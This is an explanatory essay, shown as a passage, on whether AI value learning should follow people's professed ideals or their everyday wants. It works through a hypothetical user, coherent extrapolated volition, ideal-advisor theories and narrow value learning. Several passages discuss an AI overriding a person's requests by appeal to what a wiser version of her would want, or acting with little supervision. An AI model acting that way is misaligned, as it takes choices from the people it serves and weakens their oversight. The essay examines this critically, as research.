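# Should value learning follow people's grand ideals or their concrete modest wants?

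## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Value learning is AI research that tries to build systems that infer people's values from their words, choices and reactions, so that engineers do not have to specify those values by hand. One difficulty is that a person may describe an ideal world that would remake everything, but want something much smaller on an ordinary day. The question is which of the two an AI should weight more heavily when they conflict.

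Irene, a hypothetical user, says readily and sincerely that the best world would be one of self-governing communes without money. Day to day, she wants a quieter flat, another hour with her son, and pay that lasts the month. An AI system reads her messages, compares rents and books things for her, and may one day be able to do much more. What should it learn from her ideal, and what from her everyday wants?

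The flat, the hour and the pay are easy to act on. The system can search for somewhere away from the main road, and Irene will know soon after moving whether it understood her. What she says about communes is harder to interpret. Perhaps she dislikes having a landlord and a boss, or thinks money spoils the way people treat each other. She may be repeating her friends, or she may just be tired and upset about a rent increase. Or she may mean exactly what she says, in which case a system that spends years making her comfortable under present arrangements has missed what she cares about most.

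Her view of communes is a *professed ideal*, meaning what a person says the best life or world would be, setting practical limits aside. The flat, the hour and the pay are *concrete wants*, which are specific desires about a person's own immediate circumstances that show up in requests, choices or plans.

### What a system can learn from

A preference ranks one option above another. Economists infer a *revealed preference* from what someone chooses, while a *stated preference* is one the person reports when asked. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as Irene's wish that she did not want to look at her phone while her son is talking. Armstrong's *A theory of human values* also counts wishes about what kind of person to be as meta-preferences.

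All of this reaches a system as behaviour of one sort or another, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to read it. Treat whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and suppose that she picks better options more often than worse ones, though not always:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option she picks and r is the reward, a number for how much she values a course of events. The grounding function ψ maps the option to the course of events it stands for, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values most.

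Suppose Irene picks a quiet, expensive flat over a noisy, cheap one. The system starts evenly split between two hypotheses, that the quiet flat is worth one unit more to her overall and that it is worth one unit less. Her choice raises its confidence that she values the quiet flat more to 73 percent if β is 1, and to 95 percent if β is 3. If β is 0, she is choosing at random and the system learns nothing. How strongly her choice counts as evidence therefore depends on how competent the system assumes she is, and one choice of flat cannot show whether that assumption is right.

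The same scheme covers demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions, praise and scolding, and switching a robot off (the person could have left it running). Even shoes lined up by a door are evidence that somebody cares about tidiness. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes ratings on a bounded numerical scale.

A professed ideal can also go into the formula as language, but it fits badly. For an instruction like "Do not go over the water", ψ picks out the routes that stay dry. For "communes without money", it would have to pick out all the worlds that fit the phrase, which include both kindly villages and vicious ones. The set of options is just as unclear. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may get the options wrong when it cannot observe them, and it is hard to say what Irene was choosing between when she spoke. She may have been choosing between communes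 and capitalism, or between agreeing with her friends and starting an argument at dinner.

Choices are clearer, but they cover a limited range of situations. Revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices that people meet in real life, as Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), and nobody has ever offered Irene a moneyless commune. Even for real choices, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Choices also don't show people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships, which looks the same in the data whether ambition or social pressure drove it. The paper describes a similar problem with words. A slogan such as "Family Values" may signal group membership, or it may be shorthand for a complicated position on child welfare,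 and a system that stores only the text cannot tell which.

Researchers have mostly worked with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both theory and practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 percent started from principles, the category that would include an ideal like Irene's. These figures probably overstate the tilt toward preferences. The sample grew out of four much-cited papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. Still, by using preferences to stand for values, researchers have adopted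 a default answer to the question about Irene, mostly without arguing for it.

### Grand is not the same as reflective

The question mixes two distinctions. *Grand* and *modest* describe how much of the world a desire covers. Irene's desire for communes covers everyone, while her desire for a quieter flat covers only four rooms and a stairwell. *Reflective* and *unreflective* describe how much thought is behind a desire, such as whether the person has looked at the costs, answered the objections, perhaps tried the alternatives, and still wants it. All four combinations occur, although "ideal" sounds more considered than "want", which makes it easy to assume that grand desires are the reflective ones.

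| | Little thought behind it | Long thought behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Grand** | Irene's communes, a view she picked up at nineteen and has never tested against the question of who would make her son's asthma inhalers | The same view in a woman who has lived in two communes, kept the accounts of one, watched it nearly split, and still thinks everyone should live that way |
| **Modest** | A third episode at midnight, with work in the morning | The extra hour with her son, which Irene settled on after a year of weighing a promotion and turning it down |

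Both distinctions come in degrees. She has thought about her wish for a quieter flat, but mostly at two in the morning, so it falls somewhere in the middle of the second distinction.

Whether a desire is grand and whether it is considered are separate questions, and confusing them leads to misapplied arguments. An argument for giving weight to people's considered desires lends little support to Irene's communes, which she has not considered, but strongly supports the hour with her son. An argument against serving impulses is not an argument against serving a modest want such as a quiet flat. Anyone who favours grand ideals because they are grand needs a further reason, presumably their moral content or the number of people they affect.

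It can also be hard to tell whether a want is grand or modest. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study of 80,508 users of its Claude models, the people who hoped AI would transform society often traced that hope to an illness or a wrong diagnosis in the family. One of them, a software engineer in Poland, has a daughter with a neural disorder and wants a cure. The study's classifier put this under societal transformation, but it could equally be called a modest want that would take a medical revolution to satisfy.

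### A utopia is a present opinion

A person's professed utopia is different from what she would want at her wisest. *Extrapolation* means working out what someone would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had reflected longer. Its best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. Irene's remark about communes hasn't been extrapolated. She made it last week, with the knowledge she has now. After a year in a commune and some reading on how earlier ones fared, she might hold to it, decide to allow money after all, or drop the idea. Extrapolation could equally start from her wish about the flat, and with better information she might find that the damp bothers her more than the noise.

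Armstrong's definitions draw the same distinction. In his sense, a person has a basic preference when she judges, in her own mental model and in a reasonable situation, that one outcome is better than another. Irene's preference for her utopia qualifies because she makes the judgement now, in ordinary conditions, although it concerns very different ones. The preferences CEV would generate for her do not directly qualify, because they depend on conditions he calls "highly non-typical". If she wishes her preferences were more like those of a wiser Irene, that wish does count, because it is a meta-preference she already has.

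No one can observe the extrapolated wish, either. Gabriel notes that aligning an AI with what a person would want if she were rational and informed requires applying a corrective lens to her observed preferences, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Somebody must decide what the lens corrects. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences alone cannot determine what counts as "full information". So someone who proposes that an AI should follow Irene's ideals could mean the sentence she spoke or a forecast of what she would come to think. The forecast is a theory about her, and it may contradict the evidence of what she said.

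### Three kinds of conflict

A person's ideal sometimes forbids what she wants, though less often than it might seem. Irene can believe that the best world has no money and still accept a wage in a world that uses it, just as someone who believes that cities should have no cars can still drive to the hospital tonight. But suppose a quiet flat is available because the landlord is evicting the family who live there, and Irene's picture of a better world includes a rule she already applies to herself, that nobody should lose a home to someone who can pay more. She cannot take that flat and keep the rule. A system acting for her must determine whether her ideal only describes a distant world or is also a standard for her own conduct, because the phrase "the best world would be" doesn't specify which.

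More often the two compete for resources. Tenants who want to run the building themselves meet on Thursdays from six to seven, when she would otherwise be with her son. She can spend time with her son without violating her ideal, but she has too few evenings and must decide how to divide them. More time or money would ease this conflict but wouldn't make the eviction acceptable to her.

Sometimes the want expresses the ideal badly. Irene asks for a quieter flat, but perhaps what wears her down is having no say over the parties upstairs or the drilling at seven. A flat on the edge of the city would give her silence, a longer journey home and just as little say over the building. She may want some self-government. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the name of a value as a label that acquires a specific meaning only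 in a particular domain. In Irene's building, "self-government" could mean a vote on quiet hours. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who wants connection and ends up scrolling, which the platform records as engagement. A milder form appeared in Anthropic's interviews. Some people first asked for help with e-mail, then said they wanted more time with their families when the interviewer asked what that help would make possible.

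This reading does not fit every conflict, because sometimes Irene just wants less noise. Designers will be tempted to apply it anyway, since if the want was only a clumsy attempt at the ideal, serving the ideal resolves the conflict. But a system allowed to treat any request as a poor version of something nobler can overrule any request. The easiest check is to ask her, as the interviewer did, though asking people can also influence their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences here to limit how the system may act, rather than to set its goals. These limits include how far it may shift a person's beliefs and whether it may set their short-term wants against their longer-term values.

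### Why less supervision raises the stakes

A wrong weighting does little harm while a person approves each step. Irene looks at the list of flats and says "not that far out", and the system adjusts. To work this way, the system needs only narrow value learning, which Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes as learning the subgoals and instrumental values someone is pursuing. If Irene hands over the whole job, "find us somewhere better to live", the system has to settle on a weighting and apply it to dozens of decisions she never sees, such as which districts to rule out, what to tell a landlord, and when to give notice on the old place.

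Gabriel argued in 2020 that if AI systems work faster than people can direct them, they will have to make sound decisions by default, in situations for which nobody has given an instruction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and found that AI's growing autonomy was one of the most prominent reasons given for working on value alignment.

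People are handing more over to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were still watching. But they stepped in when something looked wrong, and a misjudged ideal may not look wrong for a long time.

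The agents can also carry out much longer jobs than they could a year ago. The evaluation nonprofit METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse than people on tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lists scoring philosophical arguments among them. Weighing Irene's communes against her flat looks much more like a judgment task than like programming, because code can be tested and nobody has a test for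 whether a week of unsupervised flat-hunting gave her ideal the weight it deserved.

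## The case for following extrapolated ideals

People who think an AI should follow Irene's ideals usually mean her extrapolated ideals, not the opinion she voiced last week. Their usual model is CEV, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a machine so powerful that its programmers would eventually lose the chance to correct it. He considered the proposal unfinished and warned that he might scrap it the following year.

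### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who faces two closed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks for that box. His helper knows the diamond is in box B. If the helper hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for but not the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and he uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

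He describes what is wrong with handing over box A in four ways: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had picked B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that it was A, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict in others. Suppose Irene takes a flat without knowing that the school next door rings a bell every forty minutes. She would have picked another if she had known, yet after a month she hardly hears it. Her choice was a mistake if we judge it by what she would have chosen with better information, but not if we judge it by whether she regrets it.

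In the diamond example, the helper corrects the request to serve the want behind it. A diamond is also a modest thing to want, so the example doesn't favour grand desires over small ones.

Yudkowsky later explained how a machine might make such a correction, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posts as crazy88. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that she takes for water. An accurate model of her mind will predict that she drinks it. But if the AI can separate what she values from what she believes, it can put its own beliefs in place of hers and run the model again. In the notation of decision theory, she picks the action a with the highest value of

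Σₒ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, p(o | a) is how likely she thinks each outcome is if she takes the action, and u(o) is how much she values it. The simplest kind of extrapolation keeps u and replaces p with more accurate probabilities. If Fred is 80 percent sure the diamond is in box A, and values getting it at 1 and an empty box at 0, then A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. With the helper's knowledge, A scores 0 and B scores 1, even though Fred's values haven't changed.

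Real people don't store u separately. Yudkowsky says in the same comment that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it is itself a hard problem. Most objections to extrapolation start from this difference between Fred and real people.

### What the definition asks for

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the correction from one belief to a whole mind, and from one person to everyone alive. Yudkowsky defines it as what humanity would wish under four conditions, with rules for combining the results.

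Fred's boxes illustrate the condition that we "knew more". This condition sometimes gives no clear answer. For example, Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty.

Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" to cover better reasoning from the same facts, whether that means thinking more quickly or more cleverly. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, she would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough, and would prefer that.

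The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" takes meta-preferences into account. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Irene's wish about her phone would count in the same way, although a system that learned only from her choices would conclude that she prefers the phone.

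The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would influence one another, not just what each would decide alone. It may ignore influences they would rather not have, such as the most appealing trash television. Irene's opinion of communes would have to survive arguments with people who had left one and people who never wanted to join.

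The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky would count the strength and clarity of a preference as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. Researchers dispute how much the extrapolated wishes would agree. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* lists the similarity of human brains as one reason to expect some agreement.

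People's extrapolated wishes also govern the procedure itself. The AI counts one of Fred's desires only if Fred would want it counted. If humanity's extrapolated wish is for some other procedure, or for no such AI at all, the system replaces itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic" for this reason. He intended it as a way of asking people what arrangement they want, and expected them to move on to something better.

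### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that could overrule any request by citing what a wiser version of the person would want would be dangerous. Yudkowsky described three quantities, which he called ad hoc, for judging how much the AI should trust an extrapolation.

*Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. If Irene might reasonably come to want communal life or to loathe it, depending on choices she hasn't made yet, her extrapolated wish has a wide spread. The AI should keep both possibilities open and wait for her to decide.

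*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. Irene would be muddled about the flat if she resented the system for choosing one and equally resented having to choose for herself. Muddled wishes count for less, whether they support a plan or oppose it.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Her actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

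All three weaken the AI's permission to act, and its permission to bring things about weakens faster than its permission to prevent them. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves have an 80 percent chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, partly because a prevented action can often still be taken later. When spread and muddle become too large, a young system should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

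These limits are less secure than they look. Before publishing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about how much agreement each action requires might not belong in the initial dynamic. He worried that permanent rules of compromise would make a bad first design hard to replace. A strong enough agreement among extrapolated people might therefore rewrite the rules that were supposed to restrain it.

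### Mistaken wants and mistaken morals

People correct one another's requests all the time. In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade because you think he would ask for it if he could see what you see. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. People usually want a thing for a reason, and the reason includes beliefs about the world.
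2. Some of those beliefs are false.
3. When the belief is false, granting the want can defeat the reason for it.
4. Helping someone means serving the reason.

It follows that a better-informed helper should sometimes depart from what someone literally asked for. This is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to justify CEV. As Yudkowsky says, Fred's helper can also just tell him where the diamond is, and then Fred's request will match his volition. Extrapolation is needed only when telling doesn't work, because there are too many decisions to discuss or the explanation would take years. An AI that handles Irene's move on its own faces the first problem every day, and one that makes decisions about the future of humanity would face both.

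The other argument is that a powerful AI could preserve our moral errors. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points out that plenty of living people remember segregated buses, and asks whether we will look like barbarians in a few years too. Every earlier society held some moral views that its descendants came to regard as terrible, so ours probably does as well. If we would want those views corrected, we shouldn't build an AI that preserves them.

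A glorious death is a professed ideal, so the Greek example counts against building anyone's present utopia, including Irene's. But learning only from everyday wants would not have avoided the problem. In 1800 an American planter's ordinary wishes for a good harvest and a well-run house depended on slavery, and a system that served those wishes would have helped sustain slavery.

The programmers can't solve the problem by writing in the correct principles either, since they make mistakes like everyone else. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong, then asking what advice their enemies would want them to follow. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless. It might work better to suggest that they look for what they, and everybody else, would want with more knowledge and more thought. Yudkowsky concludes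 that he should take the same advice himself. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept a machine with the other's number built in, but both could accept one that works out the answer from evidence.

The comparison with physics is limited because the physicists could check the machine's answer with another experiment. If an extrapolation reached a moral conclusion that horrified everyone alive, they could not easily tell whether the error was in their morals or in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks some horror is guaranteed even if everything goes well, since most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but the judge would face the same difficulty. People can confirm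 the corrections made by a short extrapolation, which is where the argument from false beliefs is strongest. The argument from moral error often depends on longer extrapolations that they can't check.

### The ideal advisor in philosophy

Philosophers had been working on similar ideas for more than a century. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good is what he would now desire if he could accurately foresee the results of everything he might do. In 1979, Richard Brandt based a similar theory on the desires people would have if they were fully informed.

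Muehlhauser and Williamson use a trip to the cinema to show what is wrong with the simplest version. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so has no desire to look them up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an advisor. He identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. Michael Smith used the same structure for reasons for action, holding that people have most reason to do what their fully informed and rational selves would do, or would advise them to do. Philosophers call such accounts *ideal-advisor theories*, and Arbital lists Railton's among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this family as a basis for machine ethics in 2012.

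If a person's fully informed self acts as her advisor, following her extrapolated ideals can mean serving her concrete wants. A fully informed Irene might be convinced that communes are best and still tell the actual Irene to take the quiet flat, because she knows that no good commune has a place free and that the boy needs to stay near his school.

### Could one advisor compare many lives?

In 1994 David Sobel attacked the assumption that an ideal advisor could judge all the lives open to a person. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

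1. A person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her.
2. To be fully informed about some lives, the advisor has to experience them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. She would therefore have to live them one at a time, forgetting each before the next began, and recover all the memories at the end.
5. Suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, and the advisor who does the remembering now sees that life from a viewpoint formed by all the others.
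6. So she may be unable to judge the lives properly.

Suppose the advisor has to compare twenty years in a commune with twenty years in the quiet flat. She would have learned to find privacy slightly shameful in the commune and come to need it in the flat. When both sets of memories return, it is unclear whether she would judge as the woman from the commune or the woman from the flat, and Sobel thought the experience might drive her mad. He also objected that a person's informed judgments change over time, so she has many possible advisors, who may disagree. He added that an advisor used to near-perfection might see an ordinary life as some people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

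Connie Rosati worried in 1995 that a person may have no reason to care what an idealized version of herself would advise if that advisor's character is too different from her own. In a review, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but she may lack that empathy herself, so it is unclear why the advisor's wishes should matter to her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate recommends it. Rosati also doubted that such an advisor is possible. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor would need to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

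Norlin replies that these arguments apply only to an advisor who knows everything about the person's options. Much of the difficulty goes away if being informed means knowing whatever the person is capable of knowing. This reply suits CEV fairly well at short distances, where by definition the person would readily agree with her extrapolated volition if she heard it explained, but it helps much less at long distances.

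Rosati also argued that these theories cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their present motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), answers that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. On this view, an AI extrapolating Irene has to start from what she thinks about communes as well as what she does about flats.

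Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that an AI only needs a method of finding out what is good for someone that is accurate enough to be useful. Railton's account has to give a definite and plausible answer in every case, because he was trying to say what a person's good is. For the AI's method, they suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would model many versions of Irene, starting from different times in her life and developing in different directions, and let them vote and trade. One would have spent years in a commune and another would have stayed near the school, so no single version would have to live every life or have her memory wiped.

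The parliament deals well with the amnesia problem and offers a way to combine conflicting advice. But none of its members has lived all the lives, so all of them may misjudge some, and if most of the possible Irenes went mad, a randomly selected parliament would consist mostly of mad Irenes. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the "better off dead" objection probably still holds. However, Sobel's argument shows only that an advisor may misjudge very different lives, and Irene's own judgment has the same weakness, since she has never lived in a commune either.

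### Could different extrapolations give different answers?

A parliament needs rules, and somebody has to choose them. This leads to a more general objection:

1. Irene has no finished list of values for the AI to read. Her wants, habits, principles and ideals conflict.
2. To extrapolate her, the AI has to settle those conflicts, and reasonable procedures may settle them differently.
3. The facts don't show which procedure is correct if what is good for her simply is whatever the correct procedure produces.
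4. Her present opinions can't safely choose the procedure, because they may conflict or be mistaken. Her improved self can't choose it either, because the AI needs a procedure to produce that self.
5. So there may be no single answer to what she would want on reflection.

The order of events alone could lead Irene to different conclusions. One version of Irene reads about the collapse of several communes, then visits one and notices every quarrel. Another spends a happy year in a commune, then reads the same books and decides that the founders of the failed communes were careless. Both end up with the same information, but each thinks the other made a mistake.

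Deciding what counts as learning can be just as hard. A commune whose members eat together and sing every evening might win over almost anyone who stayed a year. If Irene joined, she might say afterwards that she had discovered what matters, while her sister might say she had been worn down. Arbital describes an extreme case, in which a rotating pattern of pixels hacks the brain, and proposes counting only arguments that meet conditions we would endorse. But brainwashed people endorse their brainwashing, so the AI has to know whose endorsement to use.

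David Enoch questioned in 2005 why anyone who thinks attitudes create value would idealize those attitudes. Idealizing attitudes is like checking the battery in a watch, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong, so there would be no reason to check the battery.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer to the circularity. He agrees that you cannot ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because the question already needs a definition. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting person to continue, keeping track of the growing distance from who you are now. The extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different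 final ones, and does not mind as long as each leads somewhere good.

His better reply relies on the idea of spread. If two sound procedures give different answers, the AI should treat the question as open and leave it alone. Arbital applies this to people's wishes. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a machine but people would differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to them. Irene's possible selves may disagree about communes, but hardly any would want her son to go without his inhaler.

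The objection is therefore a serious problem for extrapolation as a definition of what is good for a person, but a much smaller one for extrapolation as a cautious method for an AI. However, the more often the AI has to stop because its procedures disagree, the less it can do for someone based on her extrapolated wishes, and the more it has to rely on what she actually asks for.

### How defenders restated the view

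Later versions of CEV idealize people further and are more cautious about when to try it. In Arbital's restatement, people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, and understand themselves perfectly. Arbital recommends attempting this only if the builders are extremely confident that they can direct a superintelligence at a complicated target. It recommends limited tasks for their first very advanced AI and suggests that CEV might be a goal everyone on the project could accept for the second. One reason to wait is that even "know more" requires interpretation, so the builders would first need an AI that reliably understands what they mean.

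The restatement also covers the possibility that most people turn out to be selfish at heart, for example if 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would happily allow the enslavement of artificial people. Arbital suggests that the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could be used once to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If that failed too, it would shut down. Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," which already allowed for something similar.

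In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning about using Bostrom's parliament to combine different people's wishes. In the original version, delegates bargain knowing that if talks fail, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that a few delegates who wanted to harm the others could exploit this. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the parliament, and the outcome they would impose is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would hand over all its resources to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try.

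### What would happen to Irene's communes

Under CEV, the AI would treat Irene's description of her utopia as evidence about her rather than as a target. It would correct any mistakes in the factual guesses that parts of it depend on, such as how people share work when nobody gets paid, or whether a moneyless society could make inhalers. It would also leave out any motives she would prefer it not to count, such as wanting her friends' approval. The remaining wish might be for secure housing and a say over her building, whether or not the building used money.

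If she still wanted communes for everyone, the AI would not build them just because she wanted them. A grand ideal affects other people, who have their own wishes, and in the 2004 paper Yudkowsky made it easier to block an agreement than to create one. But he didn't rule out her utopia, and his list of futures that might shock people today included one in which humanity abandons private property.

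Irene's flat would mostly remain her own business. Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's extrapolated wishes would choose a few background rules for the world and leave the details of people's lives to them. He also argued that a helpful friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought people are unreliable at extrapolating each other and too keen to interfere for someone else's good. An assistant that knows Irene from a few months of messages has at least the first fault. If it finds out about the school bell, it should tell her and let her choose.

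## The case for following concrete wants

Yudkowsky would have an everyday assistant let Irene choose the flat, but would have a far more powerful AI extrapolate what humanity would want. Paul Christiano, lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI from human comparisons, has argued that even a very capable AI may not need to extrapolate that far. If it helps people with what they are already trying to do, they may be able to work out their larger values for themselves.

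### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In an essay for Arbital, Christiano describes a spectrum of value learners. At one end, an *ambitious* value learner learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to carry on without her. If she died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals very different from hers because it expects them to serve her real aims better.

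A *narrow* value learner keeps to the subgoals a person is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors. For Irene, it would look for a quiet flat near the school at a rent she can pay. An ambitious learner might decide that a cheaper flat across the city would leave her more money for a housing movement, and start steering her towards it.

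A narrow want can still be a considered one. People who discuss Christiano's proposals sometimes speak of "short-term preferences-on-reflection", which *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains as what you would want to happen soon if you had a long time to think about it. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero can guess its next move instantly and often finds a better one after a long search, but it is still only choosing the next move. A narrow learner can therefore use Irene's considered view of the flat without having to predict her considered view of communes.

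Christiano thinks ambitious value learning is hard because people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. An ambitious learner would also need answers about population ethics and technologies that nobody has foreseen. He doubts that "what I want" refers to a single thing in many of these cases. When someone's preferences conflict, a narrow learner only has to do as well as that person would, plus make any improvements that people would reliably recognise.

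A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use that ability. The drawback of following concrete wants is that it may not let them, and Christiano concedes that it isn't clear whether anything short of the ambitious approach would.

### The bootstrapping argument

His most hopeful answer is that people and their assistants could build up to those plans together:

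1. People's present goals include understanding the world, finding out what they want, gaining resources and staying in control of their AI systems.
2. An AI can learn these goals without settling what people ultimately value.
3. If it serves them well, people become better informed and better able to plan.
4. They can then reflect on their long-term values and form more sophisticated plans, again with an AI's help.
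5. So the AI may not need to settle their ultimate values for them.

The AI could also help with the reflection. Suppose Irene is thinking about communes and forgets an objection she meant to answer. A narrow learner can remind her without having any view on communes, because she was already trying to answer it. Christiano suggests that a process like this might eventually define value, so that an outcome is good if the person would judge it good after long deliberation, whether real or hypothetical. If the deliberation is hypothetical, the AI has to predict where the person's thinking would lead, and most of the difficulties with extrapolation return.

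Other researchers reason similarly. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and others, which assumes that aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe doesn't require first answering the hard philosophical questions about values.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Irene could spend her free evenings reading about failed communes or watching television, and an assistant that follows her wants has no particular reason to prefer the reading. If her wants have already shrunk to fit what she thinks she can get, an assistant that serves them well may leave her where she is. Christiano also accepts that such AI systems have only as much foresight as their users, and that the users would need to be roughly the systems' intellectual peers. He thought this might be realistic if working with AI made people more capable as the systems improved. If the length of the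 tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every few months, people will have to improve very fast.

### Evidence, autonomy and correction

Bootstrapping might make it safe to leave the grand questions open. There are also more direct reasons to trust what people want day to day.

People test their concrete wants all the time. Irene has spent hundreds of evenings with her son and knows what she gets from them, and if the new flat disappoints her, she will find out within weeks. She has never tested her opinion of communes this way.

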